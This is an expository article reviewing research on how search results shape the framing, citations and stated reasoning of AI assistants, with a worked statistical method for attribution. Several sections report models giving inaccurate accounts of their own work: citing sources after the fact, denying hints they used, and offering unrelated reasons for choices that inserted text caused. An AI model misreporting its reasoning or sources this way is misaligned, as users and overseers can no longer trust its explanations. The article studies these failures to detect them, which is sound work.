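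The scores are a poor guide to stance, because a text that rejects a treatment can use much the same words as one that recommends it. In a sample pair of answers, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was given no passages. With a plain prompt, it answered that the evidence did not support treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin. With the enhanced prompt, it wrote that the combination "has shown promise". But Gemini's score for similarity in meaning to the articles that endorse such drugs was lower with the enhanced prompt (0.75) than with the plain one (0.81).

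In the second paper, Salari and colleagues tested five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At every temperature, answers written with passages were closer to the articles than closed-book answers were. They write in their abstract that transfer is strongest at moderate temperatures. With the enhanced prompt, similarity did peak at 0.5, but with the regular prompt it kept rising up to 0.9. The differences were also tiny. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose answers were most similar to the articles, similarity of meaning stayed between 0.85 and 0.864. Temperature is therefore unlikely to explain a noticeable slant, though it does make individual answers vary more.

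In a further test, GPT-4o-mini was told to stay strictly neutral and not adopt the discourse. Similarity fell, most in wording and least in meaning. So an instruction to be neutral may remove the words that would have pointed to a page while leaving more of the page's content in place. Even if the congestion answer had said "charge" throughout, it could still have opened with the cost because of pages A and B.

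### Tone

Vocabulary also affects how an answer sounds to its reader. *TA-RAG* (Kang and McCosker, 2026) argues that retrieved documents bring their own tone and that requests such as "use plain language" often come too late to change it. In one example, an assistant for people with HIV retrieves clinical guidelines that use the term "HIV patient", while people in such communities prefer "person living with HIV". The assistant may repeat the clinical term even when every fact in its answer is correct. It may also copy the reading level of an expert textbook, or answer a distressed person in the flat style of an official protocol.

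Kang and McCosker argue for a new design rather than report an experiment. Their examples are plausible, but part of their reasoning is doubtful. They write that the documents shape the answer before the model processes any instructions. But each token of the answer depends on both at once, so the two more likely compete. The neutral prompt in the COVID-19 study suggests that instructions can have some effect on wording even when documents are present.

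### Repetition and order

Websites often copy each other, so five search results may contain one argument five times. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied this with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested Yes/No questions and 15,058 web documents. Naphade first asked each model a question with no documents, then added documents that opposed its answer, up to a maximum of ten. In one condition these were different documents from the web. In the other, they were paraphrases of a single document. This is how often the models changed their answers:

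| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

The paraphrases added no new evidence, but they changed more answers than the different documents did in all four models. Among the answers that changed, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases to change one, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 different documents. Naphade compares the effect of the paraphrases to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it several times.

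The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of repetition. GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side for the average question, so some runs that used different documents may have run out of them, while the paraphrases could continue to ten. The paraphrases, written by a language model, may also have been clearer than the original web pages, three-quarters of which were rated "weak" for the quality of their evidence. It is safer to conclude that repeating one argument changes many answers than that repetition changes more answers than variety does.

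The effect shrank when models started with one document on each side. They changed their answers less often, and different documents now influenced Llama more than paraphrases did. Paraphrases were still stronger in some cases for the smaller models. This fits the evidence from the stance experiment that a one-sided page has less influence when other pages supply the opposing case.

The order of the documents mattered much less. Models kept their original answer more often when the document that agreed with it came first, but for Llama the difference was only 3.5 percentage points.

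Naphade also reports that larger models are harder to sway. That would matter for current assistants, but the evidence is weak. The measure is supposed to be the average size of the shift in a model's probability of answering Yes. Llama's reported value is 0.0074, almost exactly the net change in its average probability, from 0.681 to 0.688, so shifts towards Yes and towards No may have cancelled each other out. In the test with each question's full set of documents, the 70-billion-parameter Llama changed its answer more often (12.1% of questions) than the much smaller Qwen (10.4%).

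Naphade asked Llama which document had influenced it most on each of 200 questions, then compared its choice with the document whose removal changed its probabilities most. The two matched in 26% of cases, against roughly 11% for random guessing among about nine documents, so the model's report contains some information but not nearly enough to rely on. The test is harsh when several documents each support the same answer, because removing any one of them may change little.

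### Dates, sources and authors

A search tool may give a model information about a page as well as its text. In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, Chiang and Lee (2024) tested whether such information affects the answer. They gave a model two pages with opposite answers and swapped only their dates, web addresses or visual design, so that only the swap could explain a change in the model's answer. To stop models from relying on what they had learned in training, they invented 125 questions about things that don't exist, such as a project to edit the genes of leopards.

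Dates had a large effect on most of the ten models. When GPT-4-turbo was told the current date and had to answer in one word, it answered No to 92.8% of the questions if the page supporting No was dated 2024 and the page supporting Yes was dated 2020. With the dates reversed, it answered No to 20.0%. Without the current date, the gap was smaller, at 76.0% against 42.4%. Llama-2-13B hardly responded to the dates when it answered directly.

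Trusting the newer of two pages is often sensible, especially when a model knows nothing else about the question. But the pattern was mostly the same for real questions. If page A on congestion pricing is a recent opinion piece and page C is an older evaluation, the date alone could give page A's view more weight.

Swapping the web addresses made little difference. Some models mentioned where a page came from but did not favor the more reliable source. That may no longer hold, because *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have hidden preferences among sources that steer what they write. The Claude 3 models tended to adopt the answer from a styled page over one in plain HTML, but visual design can only matter when an assistant views pages as images.

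Labelling documents as written by a human or a language model can change which ones a model cites. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on answering questions from search results and citing the documents that contained the answer. The researchers added these labels to each document, sometimes correctly and sometimes swapped. Adding them changed citation quality by 3 to 18%, and the models tended to favor documents labelled "human" even when a language model had written them.

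For example, when a language model had written the relevant document, 45.4% of Llama 3's citations were correct if the document was labelled that way and 57.2% if it was labelled "human". The share of correct answers barely changed, at 73.0% and 74.8%. Abolghasemi and colleagues did not measure framing, but their result is a reason to be careful about using citations to trace it, because a label can change which page the model cites with little effect on the accuracy of its answer.

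### Framing that the model changes

A model can also change a page's framing when it writes an answer. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 21.86% of cases, averaged over all four models and both kinds of text. The rates ranged from 14.5% for Llama-3-8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, both on the reviews.

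Complete reversals were rare. The most common change was from positive to neutral in the reviews and from negative to neutral in the interviews. But 7.3 to 8.6% of the interview summaries changed from neutral to negative. Some of these changes may be errors by the labelling model, since neutral and mildly negative text are hard to tell apart. Alessa and colleagues also found that about 6% of summaries were noticeably closer to the opening of the text than to its middle. If a review starts with praise and turns critical halfway through, such a summary could leave out some of the criticism.

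*Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compared news summaries from 27 systems with summaries written by people. Several of the language models framed the news more often than the human writers did, and the rate varied with the model and the topic. This is consistent with the tendency towards neutral summaries, because a text can be neutral in sentiment and still present an issue from one angle. For example, "Congestion pricing is in effect a tax on drivers" expresses no strong feeling but frames the policy as a tax.

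Both studies used summarization, where the model has a single text to follow, and Alessa and colleagues used small or older models, so the rates they found may not apply to an assistant that combines five pages. The findings still affect how to interpret a difference in framing between a page and an answer. If the pages about congestion pricing were neutral and the answer was hostile, the model may have added the hostility while condensing them. A closed-book answer might not reveal this, because the change could depend on having a text to condense. A balanced answer also doesn't show that the pages were balanced, since the model may have toned them down.

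## Why material taken from sources can read as the model's own reasoning

Wording that matches a page and citations that point to one are unreliable evidence of where an answer's slant came from, because a model can arrive at the same sentences in different ways.

The answer in the congestion example begins, "Congestion pricing is in effect a tax on drivers. Entering the city centre costs $10 a day, and commuters with no bus or train nearby have to pay it." The model could have arrived at this opening in at least three ways.

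### Paraphrase, elaboration and post-rationalisation

The model may paraphrase an argument from a source without citing it. Suppose page A contains the sentence "The driver tax punishes workers whose neighborhoods the transit map forgot," and the model writes that the tax hurts commuters with no bus or train. Without a citation, this reads like the model's own view of who pays.

Or the model may have taken a frame from a source and built on it. Suppose page A calls the fee a "driver tax" and complains about the price but doesn't mention commuters. The model picks up the word "tax". Writing about taxes often discusses people who can't avoid paying, so the model adds the point about commuters from what it learned in training. No page supplied that point, but the model might have made it later, or not at all, if page A had said "charge".

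The third possibility is post-rationalisation, in which the model produces a statement and then attaches a source that did not produce it. In this case, the model already tends to call the fee a tax and would have written both sentences with search switched off. It cites page A because page A matches what it wrote, and the citation makes the page look like the origin of the claim.

A citation can also be lost before the final answer is written. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research assistants in which several model-driven components, called agents, search, summarize and pass text to each other. One error it tracks is an agent relying on material that arrived without a citation. In such a system, page A's argument could reach the answer-writing agent with no citation attached, leaving that agent no page to credit.

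### Checks that compare the answer with the pages

The simplest check counts the words that an answer shares with a page, but it misses a good paraphrase. The answer's clause about commuters makes the same argument as the sentence about the transit map on page A, but they have no words in common. Comparing meanings with an embedding model would work better here.

Neither method would show why an elaboration appears in an answer. The point about commuters isn't on page A in any wording, so both would attribute it to the model. That is correct for the point's content, but not for what prompted it. The only trace of page A is the word "tax", which is too common to prove anything.

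An entailment check tests whether a page supports a sentence, usually with a classifier trained on pairs of texts to judge whether one follows from the other. This can match a paraphrase to its source, but it gives a misleading result for an elaboration. The check would show that page A does not support the point about commuters, and a reader might conclude that the model had made it up. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2026) notes that existing methods often label true statements as hallucinations because the retrieved text doesn't explicitly support them.

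An entailment check can't detect post-rationalisation, however good the classifier is, because the page and the sentence are the same whether the model used the page to write the sentence or cited it afterwards.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested entailment checks on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They took answers that contained a number, usually a date, replaced that number with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. They then measured how well four entailment models could tell the two groups apart. The 24 results averaged 0.532 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

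Abbas and colleagues conclude that the cause is structural, because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. Their test doesn't quite show this. They had removed the original number from every passage, so the passages contradicted the claims from memory, and a good checker should have given those claims low support scores. But for one of the models, the main checker gave the claims from memory a higher average score (0.329) than the claims from the passages (0.214). The checkers seem to give high scores when the rest of the passage fits, even if the date is wrong. A better checker could fix this, but it still couldn't help when page A does support the sentence.

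Citation audits also often check only whether sources support claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant and whether the facts matched. None of these checks shows what caused a model to make a claim. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) adds that a report can be misleading even if every citation is correct, because the pages an agent reads are a selective sample. Checking individual sentences can't reveal what the sample left out.

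### Planting phrases in other documents

To detect post-rationalisation, researchers have to change what the model reads. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* with Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They call a citation faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. An entailment check tests only whether the document supports the claim.

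Wallat and colleagues used 1,444 real questions answerable from Wikipedia and gave the model five passages for each. The model wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them. It attached its citations to short phrases, typically about four tokens long. The researchers took one of these phrases, pasted it onto the end of a different document and asked the question again. They reasoned that a few words without context don't support a claim, so a model that cites the altered document is probably just matching words.

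The researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. They then added that name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage as well.

They planted phrases in three kinds of document:

| Document that received the phrase | Runs | Phrase appeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered document for it |
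|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages cover only the runs in which the phrase appeared again, because there was no matching citation to examine in the others.

In their abstract, Wallat and colleagues write that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% is the rate at which planting a phrase in one kind of document led Command-R+ to cite it. Ordinary pages contain no planted phrases, so the figure doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The new citation also didn't necessarily replace a good one, since the model still cited the two original passages in the Carl Weathers example. It is safer to conclude that Command-R+ often cites a relevant-looking document because the document contains the right words.

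### The control run

An altered document might have contained enough information to answer the question, in which case citing it would be reasonable. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited an altered document and asked the question again with fewer documents. They counted how often the phrase came back:

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | All the originally cited documents | One originally cited document | Altered document alone |
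|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 116 | 35 | 35 | 18 |
| Relevant but not cited before | 273 | 111 | 100 | 57 |
| Cited before for something else | 290 | 115 | 93 | 40 |

They had expected the original documents to do better than this and the altered ones to recover almost nothing. Instead, the phrase came back in 14 to 21% of cases with the altered document alone, and in only 30 to 43% with the original documents, by their calculation. (The counts in the table give a maximum of 41%.)

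The low rate for the original documents is odd, because if they led the model to produce the phrase the first time, they should do so again. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may be unstable or that some of the original citations were unfaithful. The model may also have given the same answer in different words. With the altered documents, it may have answered from memory or taken the planted phrase as a hint. A few of the documents might also have contained the claim, though a preliminary look suggested they didn't.

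Wallat and colleagues don't report a run with no documents, which would have shown how often the model produced the phrase from memory, so their experiment doesn't establish that the answers came from memory. The model could have taken "Carl Weathers" from one of the original passages, then matched the same words in another document when adding citations. The citation to Nixon's speech would be wrong, but the answer would still depend on a retrieved page, so a bad citation doesn't prove that the search results had no influence.

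Research on the internal workings of a model makes it plausible that a model can produce an answer and its citations separately. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss studied a model with 8 billion parameters and found that a citation can come from a separate process that follows rules of thumb and runs while the model writes the answer.

### How common post-rationalisation is

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the planting test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The model had to give each sentence exactly one citation, so the altered passage could gain a citation only if another passage lost it. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers inserted four words from that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the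 same answer but cited the plot summary.

Researchers planted phrases in passages that the model had not cited. The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web text. They also considered what would happen without the planted phrase, a control that Wallat and colleagues lacked. Removing the phrase restores the original prompt, and because the software always picked the most probable token, the model would give the same answer and citation as before. The phrase must therefore account for essentially the whole effect.

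The control matters more for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer gives a rate of 79 to 90%, but the same count gives 100% with nothing planted. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the planted phrase, so citations for other sentences don't explain their 55%.

The one-citation rule may partly explain why these rates are so much lower than those for Command-R+. Command-R+ cited about three documents per phrase, so it could add another without dropping one. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, including those where the phrase did not reappear.

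They describe about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful, but this rate, too, is for planted phrases. They also acknowledge that the model could have been following instructions when it cited the altered passage, since their prompt told it to answer only from the passages and the altered passage did contain the words.

Training a model to give correct answers did not make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Two cited sources about as faithfully as the original model, and the third was slightly worse on the web questions. A small improvement is still possible, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more.

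The test by Abbas and colleagues comes closer to measuring post-rationalisation as defined, because it identifies which source of information each claim depended on. The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of those claims had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation did not indicate where a claim came from.

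These rates depended on how believable the false date was. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 17.6% when it was more than a century away. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the 8.5% figure is the better guide. Even that figure may not apply to framing, because the choice between "tax" and "charge", unlike a date, has no single correct answer.

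### Asking the model for its reasons

The user could also ask the assistant why it called the fee a tax, or read the reasoning, known as a chain of thought, that many models write before they answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues point out that this reasoning may not have caused the answer that follows it. They tested this by cutting the reasoning short at various points and asking for an answer. If the model gave the same answer as it did with the full reasoning, it had probably settled on that answer before it finished reasoning.

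Other experiments put hints in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text suggesting a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that this text significantly shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it. Later work tested reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. Some of these models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while using it. Wallat and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that such models can change their answers because of subtle hints without showing this in their reasoning.

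Reasoning models are still better than other models at describing how a cue in the prompt influenced their answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. They gave models pairs of yes-or-no questions that should have opposite answers, and found that models sometimes gave the same answer to both and justified it each time. The rate reached 13% for one model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. The low rates are only mildly reassuring, because this method can only catch justifications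 that lead to a contradiction, and an answer that calls congestion pricing a tax doesn't contradict anything.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into a model's reasoning as if the model had written it. They asked three open models for lists with an obvious member, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. They inserted an instruction to leave that item out, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name). They then asked the model why it had left the item out.

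| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Influence disclosed, extreme reason | Influence disclosed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text usually worked, and the models often gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting a variety of fields. But the disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the item had disappeared, and in another that they asked it in all 30,000 cases. If they always asked it, DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% includes many cases with no influence to disclose, and its rate in the remaining cases could be as high as 63%.

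The experiment also differs from a web search because retrieved pages arrive in the prompt, not in the model's own reasoning. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues put the same kind of hint in the user's message, and the model attributed the omission to the user's request. A model might therefore acknowledge the influence of a web page more readily than that of text it treats as its own thought. But the phrase "driver tax" on page A is not an instruction, as the user's request was, so the model may never treat it as something to report. Naphade's experiment, described earlier, did use retrieved documents, and Llama did not reliably identify which one had influenced it most.

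Whether a hint seems helpful or harmful may also affect whether a model reports it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Search results are meant to help, so a model may rarely mention their influence either, though logic puzzles are very different from policy questions.

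A model asked to explain an answer after finishing it can also write a reasonable case for the answer without identifying what led to it. In a related finding, *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* reports that when models were given the correct answer to a multi-step question and asked to explain it, their explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions they could answer correctly on their own.

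Checking whether the reasoning mentions the pages doesn't help much. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether a search agent's reasoning takes the retrieved information into account, scoring it 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Reasoning that discussed the 12 per cent fall in traffic would score 1, but the user still wouldn't know where the word "tax" came from.

Written reasoning may also be a worse guide to how a model reached its answer when the subject is familiar. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports an experiment that changed a word in a model's reasoning and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. On questions that depend on knowledge, models relied on their reasoning more often in languages where they had less knowledge. If the same is true of subjects, a model's reasoning about congestion pricing, which probably appears often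 in its training data, would reveal less about how it reached its answer than its reasoning about an obscure local policy.

### When following the pages is good judgement

A model can reason well and still adopt a page's view. The purpose of searching is to let the answer depend on what the pages contain, and if pages A and B had the best evidence, the answer should favor their view. A model can also reason well without mentioning an influence, because any short explanation has to leave something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

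We can test whether a model weighs evidence by changing its sources and seeing how its answer changes. If someone replaced "driver tax" with "congestion charge" on pages A and B and changed nothing else, the evidence would be the same, so the model's verdict on the policy should stay the same. If the pages reported a 12 per cent rise in traffic instead of a 12 per cent fall, the verdict should change. Five copies of page A should count for little more than one. If every page argued the same side, the model should point this out or search for the other side.

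The experiments described earlier suggest that current models meet this standard only partly. Chatbots rejected most of the false stories in the NPR test, but repetition and advertising techniques could still sway models even when they added no new evidence.

Abbas and colleagues observed a more promising behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B. In about a quarter of cases (140), it gave both the false value from the passages and the value it had learned, and added that the source seemed wrong. It still did this in 43 cases when the false dates were only two to five years from the true ones. One set of altered passages dated the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* to 2029. The model repeated the date but added that it seemed unusually high and could be an error. Such a warning shows that the model compared the passages with what it had learned, and it gives the reader a reason to check.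 But the model still presented the false date as its answer. The behaviour was also rare in Llama-3.1-8B (5 cases) and almost absent in the smaller Qwen models.

An answer can show good judgement and still take its framing from a source. The model might have sound reasons to conclude that congestion pricing is hard on some commuters, but call it a tax only because a page in its search results did.

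### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The Munich Regional Court I in Germany had to decide whether a summary built from web pages makes statements of its own. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), an article on an Oxford University law blog, explains that an overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. The court granted an interim injunction against Google on 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26).

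Search engines in Germany previously had some protection from liability for the results they list. According to The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, the court distinguished those results from AI Overviews, which generate new content loosely based on sources, and held Google directly liable. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports three grounds from the written judgment: the overviews are worded differently from their sources, they contain claims that appear in no source, and treating them like search results would leave victims with no legal remedy. The court rejected Google's argument that people can look further and verify what they read.

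The ruling settles for now who is responsible for the false statements, but not what caused them. According to CounterPunch, which relays a report in *Wired*, they came from misinterpreting information on the internet. If so, the web pages may have caused the accusation even though none of them supported it.

Google announced an appeal. In a statement quoted by Security Management, a spokesperson said that the decision was not yet final and that AI Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web." The injunction covers only false claims about identifiable companies. An overview that called congestion pricing "in effect a tax on drivers" could equally be Google's own statement, but nobody would have a comparable case against it, because it is a slanted description and not a false accusation.

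## Comparing answers with, without and with altered search results

Anyone who can switch off an assistant's search can test where a framing came from by asking the same question many times, changing only the search results, and counting how often the framing appears.

Two answers to the same question can differ by chance, so asking once with search and once without isn't enough to show that the search results changed the answer. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on medical questions in *This Treatment Works, Right?*. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked the same question twice in the same words. Another model then judged whether each answer described the outcome with the treatment as higher, lower, no different or uncertain. The two answers agreed only 76.2% of the time. Some of the disagreement may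 come from errors by the judge, but someone comparing a single pair of answers could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the search results.

### Setting up the comparison

In the congestion example, the frame under suspicion is that the fee is first of all a cost to drivers. The test has six steps:

1. Save the full text of pages A to E, because web pages and search rankings change.
2. Fix the question and the settings. Every run uses the same wording, model and temperature, in a new conversation with memory switched off.
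3. Write down the frame to count. Here, an answer counts if it calls the fee a tax or a burden on drivers, or if the first effect it mentions is what drivers pay.
4. Collect 40 answers in each of four conditions: no search, the original pages, irrelevant pages of the same total length, and pages with the opposite slant. Live search stays off throughout, and the pages go into the message as text. The 160 runs take place in random order.
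5. Give the answers to someone who doesn't know which condition each came from, and have that person apply the rule.
6. Compare the rates.

By this rule, an answer that begins "Congestion pricing is in effect a tax on drivers" counts as having the frame. One that begins "Congestion pricing reduces traffic" counts only if it later calls the fee a tax or a burden. The sample excludes the answer that first raised the suspicion, because somebody picked it for having the frame.

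The comparison needs the irrelevant pages because having any text to condense might change an answer. In the stereotype experiment described earlier, for example, documents lowered GPT-3.5's age bias whichever side they took. The opposite pages test whether the answer's framing changes with the side the documents take. Real pages that favor the policy will differ from pages A to E in their facts as well as their framing. To isolate the framing better, an experimenter can edit copies of pages A to E to say "congestion charge" and open with the fall in traffic, while keeping every fact. These copies take more work, and clumsy editing could make them less persuasive than the originals.

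Collecting the answers in random order protects the test if the company updates the assistant halfway through. It also matters that the investigator decides which answers get pages. If the assistant chose when to search, whatever prompted the search, such as a question about this year's prices, might also change the framing.

Setting the temperature to zero may look like a good way to remove the noise, but it can make a small effect look total. Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2025), in *TempPerturb-Eval*, give the standard formula for the probability of a token:

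$$p(v_k) = \frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

Here l_k is the model's score for token v_k and T is the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing between "tax" and "charge", and at a temperature of 1 the pages raise the probability of "tax" from 45% to 55%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the more probable word, so the same pages would seem to change every answer from "charge" to "tax". Running the comparison at the assistant's normal temperature gives a fairer picture of how much the pages matter.

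The temperature has to be the same in all four conditions. Zhou and colleagues replaced, deleted or masked parts of the supporting text for 600 questions and ran five models at a range of temperatures. In most of the models, temperature affected the variability of the answers more than the altered text did. They measured similarity to a correct answer, not framing. The GPT models became very variable only at temperatures of 1.4 and above, so variability caused by temperature is probably a minor problem for an assistant at ordinary settings.

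### The example with 40 answers in each condition

Suppose the test gives these results:

| Condition | Answers with the cost-to-drivers frame | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 8 of 40 | 0.20 |
| Original pages | 28 of 40 | 0.70 |
| Irrelevant pages | 9 of 40 | 0.225 |
| Opposite pages | 4 of 40 | 0.10 |

The effect of the original pages is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so the frame is 50 percentage points more common with them than without them. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary between repeats of the test, is

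$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{40} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{40}} \approx 0.096$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 0.50 estimate, from about 0.31 to 0.69. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference, but the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger than the estimate.

The irrelevant pages raised the rate by only 0.025, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.20, so there is no sign that extra text alone produces the frame. The rate was 0.475 higher with the original pages than with the irrelevant ones (0.28 to 0.67). The opposite pages lowered the rate from 0.20 in the closed-book condition to 0.10, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.25 to 0.05, so forty answers are too few to tell whether those pages suppress a frame that the model learned in training.

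### How many of the framed answers needed the pages

The effect of 0.50 compares two rates. Someone who has one framed answer may want to know something else: how likely is it that the frame would have been absent without the pages? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define this as the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. When an experimenter assigns the conditions at random, the two rates put limits on it:

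$$\frac{\max[0,\; P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)} \;\le\; \mathrm{PN} \;\le\; \frac{\min[P(y \mid x),\; P(y' \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here x means that the model had the original pages, x′ that it had none, y that the answer has the frame, and y′ that it doesn't. The lower limit is (0.70 − 0.20)/0.70, or 71%, and the upper limit is 0.70/0.70, or 100%. So at least 71% of the framed answers would have lacked the frame without the pages.

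The result is a range because the experiment shows how many answers have the frame with and without the pages, but not which answers the pages changed. Suppose the same 40 answers were written both ways. The 8 that have the frame without the pages might keep it, while the pages add it to 20 others. Then 20 of the 28 framed answers, or 71%, needed the pages. Or the pages might remove the frame from all 8 and add it to 28 of the other 32, so all 28 needed the pages. Both cases give 8 framed answers without the pages and 28 with them.

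The 71% is exact only if the pages never remove the frame from an answer that would have had it without them, an assumption called monotonicity. That seems plausible for pages A and B. But pages C, D and E use "congestion charge" or a similar term and could well have removed the frame from a few answers, so "at least 71%" is safer.

The lower limit is also an estimate from two small samples, and its 95% interval runs from about 45% to 85%. This matters if the standard of proof is "more probable than not". According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness if it more than doubled the risk, because doubling puts the lower limit at 50%. The frame is 3.5 times as common with the pages, but the interval for that ratio is 1.8 to 6.7, which includes values just below 2. More answers would probably settle whether the ratio is above 2.

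Averages can also hide an effect. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example in which a treatment lowers the overall rate of an outcome from 45% to 25% but still causes the outcome in some people. It raises the rate from 10% to 40% in half of the population and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other half. At least 60% of the treated people who had the outcome would therefore not have had it without the treatment. Search results could similarly add a frame under one wording of a question and remove it under another, so anyone who runs the test with several wordings should compare the rates within each wording before averaging them.

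Tian and Pearl also define the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that an answer with neither the pages nor the frame would have had the frame if the model had read the pages. In the example, it is at least (0.70 − 0.20)/0.80, or 62.5%. This is useful in cases of overdetermination, when a page may have been enough to produce the frame even if the model didn't need it.

### Why a single answer cannot be split

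The 71% is a minimum share of a group of answers. It does not mean that the framing of one answer is 71% from the pages and 29% from training. Each answer in the group either would or would not have had the frame without the pages, and nobody can observe the same answer under both conditions. Nobody can divide the phrase "in effect a tax on drivers" into a part from the pages and a part from the weights either, because the probability of every token depends on both together.

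Someone who runs a model on their own computer could generate an answer again without the pages, reusing the same random numbers, and compare it with the original. The new answer could depend on how the software uses those numbers to choose tokens. Several methods give every token exactly the same probability, but each could produce a different answer for the comparison.

### Which pattern supports which verdict

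The four rates together support one of four verdicts. These invented counts, each out of 40, show typical patterns:

| No search | Original pages | Irrelevant pages | Opposite pages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 9 | 4 | Source-induced |
| 29 | 30 | 28 | 27 | Learned |
| 18 | 32 | 17 | 8 | Both: the pages strengthen a learned frame |
| 28 | 30 | 27 | 6 | Both: either might have been enough |
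| 8 | 27 | 26 | 25 | Undetermined: any pages have the same effect |
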